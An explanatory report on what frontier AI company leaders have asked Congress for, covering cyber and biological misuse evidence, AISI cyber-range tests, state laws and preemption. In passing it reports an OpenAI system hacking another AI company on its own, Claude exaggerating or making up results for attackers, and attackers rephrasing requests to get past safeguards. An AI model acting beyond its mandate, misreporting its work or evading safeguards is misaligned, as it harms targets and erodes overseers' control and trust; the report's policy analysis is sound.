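# What the leaders of frontier AI companies ask of Congress to prevent misuse of AI

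## Who makes AI law in the United States and who is asking for it

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The heads of the companies that build those systems have asked for one, on and off, since 2023. They want rules that would make it harder to use their models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harm, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should enforce them. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed proposal within five weeks of one another, according to *Behind the Curtain*, from the news site Axios.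 President Donald Trump has opposed most such rules, and Congress has not yet passed any.

### The companies and the people who speak for them

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and is its chief executive. Dario Amodei led research there before he left to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it four years later, and he now runs Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

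Elon Musk also co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it. He heads Tesla and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta released many of its earlier models with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Of these five men, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have published the fullest proposals. Musk has joined the calls for more government oversight, and Axios had heard that Zuckerberg was writing a memo of his own.

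Officers other than the chief executive often speak for these companies, including Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, its president. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comments on policy for the company. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, signs for the whole group, including DeepMind. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also appears at White House meetings on AI, because his company sells the chips that much of the industry depends on.

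### Frontier models, misuse and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. There is no official list, and each law or proposal sets its own threshold, usually based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training (training FLOP) and sometimes also on the cost of the computing or the developer's revenue. The chief executives aim their proposals at this small class of models, not at most AI products.

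Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction, and Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026. A software company can use a list of these vulnerabilities to repair its products, but a criminal could misuse it to break into a hospital's network.

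Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intent and nobody can readily correct or stop it. A milder incident of this type has already reached Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own, according to the Associated Press story *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026). In a full loss of control, the developer would also struggle to stop the system.

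The two problems need partly different remedies. A developer can counter misuse by refusing dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who make them, and the police can pursue the culprit. These measures don't help when no user intended harm, and the developer must then rely on containing and monitoring the system itself.

Most company proposals nevertheless regulate misuse and loss of control together, which is practical because testing whether a model can break into a computer network is informative whether a criminal or the model itself might start the attack. All the state bills that CSIS compared cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and most also cover loss of control. So when a chief executive asks Congress for a law against dangerous misuse, the proposed law nearly always covers frontier AI safety more broadly.

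### What each kind of rule can compel

A federal statute is the strongest tool available. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Within constitutional limits, a statute can require companies to test their models, disclose the results and report accidents. It can set fines and create an agency to collect them. It can also grant blocking power, the legal authority to stop, delay or reverse the release of a model.

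Getting an AI statute through Congress is difficult. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced and start over.

An executive order is an instruction from the president that federal agencies must follow, and it takes effect without a vote in Congress. It binds private companies only when the president uses a power granted by an existing statute. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies may decline, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block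 launches (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The executive branch can act forcefully in some circumstances by using existing powers, but Congress designed those powers for other purposes. CSIS notes that on June 12, 2026, the government used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Executive orders are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight soon after returning to office.

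Federal agencies issue both regulations and standards. A regulation binds companies, but an agency can write one only if a statute gives it the authority. A standard is a technical document on how to do something well, and companies can ignore it unless a law, a regulation or a contract requires them to follow it.

The main agency in most proposals is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The department has tasked it with helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before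 release. CAISI cannot require a company to submit a model or stop a company from releasing one.

CAISI recently changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses the new name. The body's role is still voluntary. Its current work includes a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm compared with the tools they would otherwise have. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

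A state's laws can bind companies that do business there even if they are headquartered elsewhere. Few frontier developers could realistically stay out of California, so a California law can shape what they do across the country. A state can require disclosure or outside audits and can fine companies that fail to comply. It cannot control exports or what federal agencies do, and a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

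Voluntary commitments reach companies fastest and bind them least. The largest recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed what they promised:

- internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep them from hacking other systems in unintended ways
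- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump described it as morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, although the text leaves open that the measures could later become law. In December the companies set deadlines of December 31, 2026 for hiring their auditors and January 31, 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord gives the government no way to penalize a company that misses a deadline.

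### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It follows from the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. Even if the statute does not specify this, courts can strike down a state law if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

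How far a federal AI law preempts state law depends on how Congress writes it. Congress can set a minimum standard for every developer and let states require more, or it can forbid states from requiring anything stricter than the federal standard. It could also bar states from regulating frontier models while imposing very few requirements itself, which is the outcome defenders of state laws fear most.

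In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also raised the prospect of withholding some federal money from states whose AI laws his administration considers onerous. Six months later the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state or withheld any money, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. The order also did not seem to discourage state legislators, who had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before (Fortune, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to displace those laws reliably. In March 2026 it sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would preempt them.

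### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, but the legislatures of three large states have. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as S.B. 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar measure, S.B. 315, which was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in mid-June 2026.

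The politics have been harder in Washington. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" in September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. When the company heads came to the White House late that month, Johnson pledged "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Members of both parties told the Associated Press that more guardrails were needed, though several doubted that Congress could deliver them. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

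That may be changing. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, which goes well beyond anything in the accord. One is still a discussion draft, and any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

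Altman, Amodei and Hassabis lead rival companies, but all three want outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release. They would also rather the United States set the rules than individual states or rival national regimes. Their proposals and the bills in Congress differ on four questions.

- Who is covered? With a high threshold, a law reaches only a handful of rich companies. A lower one catches more of the models that could do harm, along with start-ups and open-weight developers that have far fewer lawyers and security staff.
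- Who tests the models? The candidates are the developers themselves, private auditors, CAISI and some new body that does not exist yet.
- Who may block a release? Amodei wants a federal agency with that power from its first day, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.
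- What happens to state law? A federal statute could leave the laws of California and other states standing, replace them with something equally demanding, or sweep them away in exchange for less. None of the three bills now on the table would preempt stronger state laws, whereas the White House has asked for a framework that would override state laws it finds cumbersome.

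## The kinds of misuse the proposals are meant to prevent

The companies' proposals focus on a few severe dangers. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) lists four: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose them because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar list but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

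Both companies name two misuse risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The evidence for them differs greatly, because researchers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and count how often it succeeds, but they can't run a comparable test with a pandemic virus.

### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could repair their software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reports Anthropic's own test results. Its main finding is that Mythos Preview can write exploits, the working code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it, much more often than earlier models. Those models could find flaws but could rarely exploit them. Claude Opus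 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, all since repaired. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated targets. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The search that uncovered it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

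Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is the report's most direct evidence that the model lets people carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't, but it is an anecdote, and Anthropic did not say how many engineers tried or how many failed. The model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from specific training, so any company that makes similar improvements is likely to end up with a model that has similar skill.

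In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the model Mythos Preview changed the case for regulation. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required disclosure, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take and Amodei feared that a detailed law would impose pointless tests while missing the real risks. He now thinks the cyber risk is clear enough to legislate against and that disclosure is no longer enough. He writes that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI systems have become tools of strategic consequence, and warns that biological risks "may soon follow."

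Much of this evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to that in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the model's launch program a public relations success, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. He also found it strange that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch.

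Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a separate scan of open-source software, the model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating.

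Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed only 75, partly because the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun. But the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. This delay is the main reason to worry about misuse, because criminals with a similar model could find the same flaws before the maintainers fix them.

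### The UK tests on simulated networks

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI cyber capabilities since 2023. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. A range tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack, which is harder than exploiting one flaw.

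AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network that AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

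Schneier's doubts look half right given these tests. Mythos Preview did better than every earlier model, but other companies caught up quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's next model reached a similar level. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Anthropic's model doubled the first version's success rate on the range and also completed an industrial control range that the first version had failed.

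AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is almost a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than a threefold increase per year.

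The Last Ones had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it set out to build harder ranges.

The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The simulated network has strong access controls and automated protection on its machines. AISI left no deliberate way in, so the model had to find one and then take administrative control of the research part of the network.

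AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the result doesn't establish perfect reliability. But the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

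Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

### What the test conditions imply about real attacks

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real, well-run network:

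- Nobody was watching. The range had automated protection but no security staff and no human or AI response to an intrusion.
- AISI had switched off a group of built-in Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services.

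The lack of defenders probably matters most, because an alert security team would have many chances to notice and stop a 15-hour attack. So the result does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a major bank for $168. That figure covers only the cost of running the model, and the attack began from a machine that already had access to the network.

The result shows that an attacker no longer needs much money or a team of experts to break into a fairly secure network that nobody is monitoring. Many organizations have no security staff on duty overnight, and most have older and messier systems than Zero Energy. The result may also understate what a determined group could do, since AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve performance. AISI tested what the models could do autonomously and did not measure how much they would help a human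 attacker, so the test is not strictly evidence of uplift.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite."

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled to find out what they could do. An ordinary customer would face refusals and monitoring. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards may stop a larger share of long attacks, since these require many steps, but a patient attacker can keep rephrasing requests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its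 "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Safeguards also don't prevent misuse of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove the safeguards. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this does not predict how soon open-weight models will match closed models' more recent jumps. If the lag holds, models as capable as GPT-6 Astra could be available without safeguards in the first half of 2027.

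### Cyberattacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and state hackers already use AI, though mostly for familiar attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up results, which slowed the attackers.

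The predicted surge in attacks was slow to appear. Martin noted in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that he expected an unprecedented number of incidents because AI could find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation.

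Three weeks later the agency reported that one had begun, with "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using automated hacking software, originally written for security testing, together with cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The software let them attack faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at a lower cost, but it gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

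Whether AI will favor attackers or defenders in the long run is disputed. Carlini and colleagues expect a turbulent transition, after which defenders will benefit most because software companies can use the same models to remove flaws before they release a product. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, which is compatible with that forecast.

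The evidence is strong enough to justify a law that requires cyber testing before release. Government testers can measure the danger, it has grown quickly, and a model can succeed completely where its predecessor failed completely. The evidence that controlling releases would stop most attacks is weaker, because many of the attackers the NCSC describes do not use the latest models. A delay would mainly give time for repairs, perhaps the few months before open-weight models catch up. This helps only if software companies and their customers use the time to install patches.

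### How researchers measure biological uplift

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would help someone produce a pandemic virus, so researchers use substitutes, the simplest of which is a knowledge test. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asks 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. This shows that a model can give specialist advice, but not that a beginner could follow it.

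In expert red-teaming, people play the part of attackers and specialists grade their plans. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND Corporation, 2024) compared teams that had a chatbot and the internet with teams that had only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Participants who used it without safeguards scored 63% on average for a plan to acquire biological weapons, while those with only the internet scored 25%. However, the groups were small, and a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

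*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI models help novices produce a virus. It reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

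AI made no significant difference to the main result. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or about four people versus five. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

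Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), found a large effect on work done at a computer. It compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Most of the novices with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

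These results are fairly consistent. AI helped novices a great deal with problems they could solve by reading and reasoning, and much less with physical work that takes practice. The need for practical skill was therefore still a substantial barrier in mid-2025. But the models in the Active Site trial were most of a year older than Mythos Preview, so the trial's result is little evidence of what the models of December 2026 could do for a novice.

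### The safeguards companies switched on

The companies took precautions before they had proof of the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. The protections include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous material about biological and other weapons. Anthropic also tightened security to make the model's parameters harder to steal. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

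These safeguards are voluntary, and they work only while the developer controls the model. Developers of open-weight models can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI tested this on models that work with proteins and found it effective and selective, though the effect may not last if someone later retrains the model. Specialized biology models are usually much smaller than frontier models, so a law that covers only models above a high threshold of training compute could miss them.

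### Why Amodei thinks biology is harder to defend

Amodei argues that severe biological risks could be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be far larger. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* explains what he called an "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology": a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get them to huge numbers of people, and much of the damage may happen before they finish.

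Software patches are easier to distribute than vaccines because nobody has to manufacture anything or give an injection. Anthropic found that serious flaws discovered by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and a company can send a finished patch to millions of computers at once, though many users install updates late. Organizations can also recover more easily from a failed cyber defense, at least when they have good backups.

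The opposing argument is that better defenses could shift the balance away from attackers. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* sets out the case for this approach, pointing out that a successful pandemic would be much harder to start if vaccines and treatments were readily available to everyone. Building those defenses would take years of investment, but Amodei expects the risk to arrive soon. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help in the meantime, whichever AI model a customer had used.

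The case for legislation on biology therefore depends more on the size of the possible harm than on proof that AI has already made an attack easier. This is a reasonable basis for a precautionary law, because an error could kill a very large number of people and nobody could reverse it. It supports mandatory testing and public funding for larger laboratory trials with current models. It does not yet show that any particular model is too dangerous to release with working safeguards.

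### Influence campaigns and other misuse

Some of the best-documented misuse of AI falls outside these proposals. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind influence campaigns run from Russia and Iran, which the news site The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a sham research center in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of the resulting claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Their AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

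OpenAI's account shows that the misuse happened but gives much less evidence of how far AI increased its effect. Front organizations, forgeries and fake journalists all existed before chatbots. The campaigns also fall well short of the harm the proposals address. Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's S.B. 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A forged document would almost never cause that much harm.

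Fraud and sexual abuse imagery usually fall below that threshold too, although they harm people every day. AISI works on both, but neither requires a frontier model, so a law limited to a handful of frontier developers would do little about them even if Congress lowered the threshold. Congress could more usefully punish the conduct, whatever tool the offender used. That is difficult for influence campaigns because US law protects a great deal of false political speech and the operators are usually abroad. For these campaigns, the evidence better supports a narrower requirement that AI companies report foreign operations to the government and the public, as OpenAI did voluntarily in this case.

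## What each company leader has asked for since 2023

In 2023 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each told the Senate that government should license or test the most powerful AI models. Over the next two years both asked for much less. OpenAI said it was worried about falling behind China, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew enough to write good rules. In 2026 both men again asked for binding federal law, and Demis Hassabis published his own plan. The heads of Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have asked Congress for far less.

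### Altman's move from licensing to voluntary partnership

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet, and independent experts to check that models met the standards. He told the senators that the models available then did not need licensing. He intended it for much more capable systems, which he thought might be a long way off.

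Six days later he published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. They also thought the world would probably need an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea Altman took up again in 2026. Companies and open-source projects working below a high threshold would need no license or audit.

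By 2025 OpenAI wanted nearly the opposite. In August 2024 it opposed California's main AI safety bill, arguing that Congress should set the rules. In March 2025, in its recommendations to the White House for the administration's AI Action Plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, with relief from state AI laws for companies that took part.

OpenAI cited competition from China as its reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap reasoning model in January 2025, and OpenAI argued that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It said burdensome rules would help Chinese competitors, who did not have to follow them. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model.

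Altman asked for less oversight in 2025 than in 2023. He could say that he had not contradicted himself, since he had reserved licensing for future systems, but models had become much more capable between the two hearings, so his 2023 reasoning supported more oversight by 2025.

### OpenAI's return to mandatory rules

OpenAI changed its position again in June 2026 with its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It asked Congress to require common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. It also wanted shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

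Lehane (2026) restated this position more urgently on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked for mandatory national rules with obligations proportionate to a model's capabilities and risks. He pointed to the abilities of OpenAI's new Astra model and to evidence that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. He also cited OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence.

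OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day. Lehane acknowledged that the company had earlier declined to back some of the bills it was now supporting, and that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI had treated regulation as a handicap in the race with China, but Lehane now wrote that the United States could not win on capability alone, because people and governments would not adopt technology they did not trust.

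He set limits on the rules OpenAI would accept. They should apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems, and Congress should not use them to restrict open-weight models indirectly. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned and said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." He did not commit the company to any particular federal bill, so his strong endorsement of regulation in principle is a weak guide to how OpenAI would respond to a specific text.

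OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on November 30, goes further by proposing a cap on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still think building smarter AI is imperative. The cap would rise over time, and developers could pass each new threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress.

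In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the essay, the education technologist Stephen Downes called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism seems fair because the plan gives no outside body the job of deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), from a newsletter on the AI industry, points out that Altman and Brockman named no role for government and no means of enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which shows some willingness to slow down without a law. The essay revives the 2023 idea of limiting the growth of frontier capabilities, and it does not change the request that Lehane made to Congress in September.

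### Amodei and Anthropic before 2026

Amodei's first request to Congress was as demanding as Altman's. He told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He recommended that new models pass rigorous safety tests before public release, including tests by outside parties and by government national security experts. He compared near-future models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if designed badly.

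He was more hesitant when a legislature drafted actual rules. California's S.B. 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. In its first public letter on the bill, in July, Anthropic offered support only if legislators amended it. The company wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes caused by their carelessness, but did not want officials to enforce detailed precautions before any harm occurred.

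Legislators accepted many of the changes. In a second letter that August, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. In 2026, Amodei wrote that he had mixed feelings about it.

Anthropic proposed a lighter federal law in July 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, and would make it illegal to lie about complying. Anthropic warned against rigid government standards because methods for testing models went out of date within months. It presented disclosure as an interim step while government, industry and academic researchers worked out better standards. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* still recommended starting with transparency and adding stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

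### The argument of *Policy on the AI Exponential*

Five months later, in June 2026, Amodei decided that the evidence had appeared. He begins his essay by observing that AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading developers' code in four years, while Congress can take several years to pass a single law. If progress continued at the same rate for another year or two, he expected systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." Legislators who waited for such systems to arrive would have no time left to respond.

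He then explains why he had not asked for binding rules sooner. He argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated costs and benefits. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Both problems were acute in 2023 and 2024, when the dangers were not yet clear.

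Amodei's evidence that early rules go wrong comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that fixed lists of requirements for future models have repeatedly misfired. Such lists, he says, are very likely to put 95% of the compliance work into requirements of little importance and to leave out some of the largest risks. When this happens, a company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

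He responded to that uncertainty by calling for transparency. If developers had to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, he argued, the public and researchers would see dangers as they emerged. Legislators could then write narrow rules against the risks that turned out to be real. Anthropic supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois for this reason.

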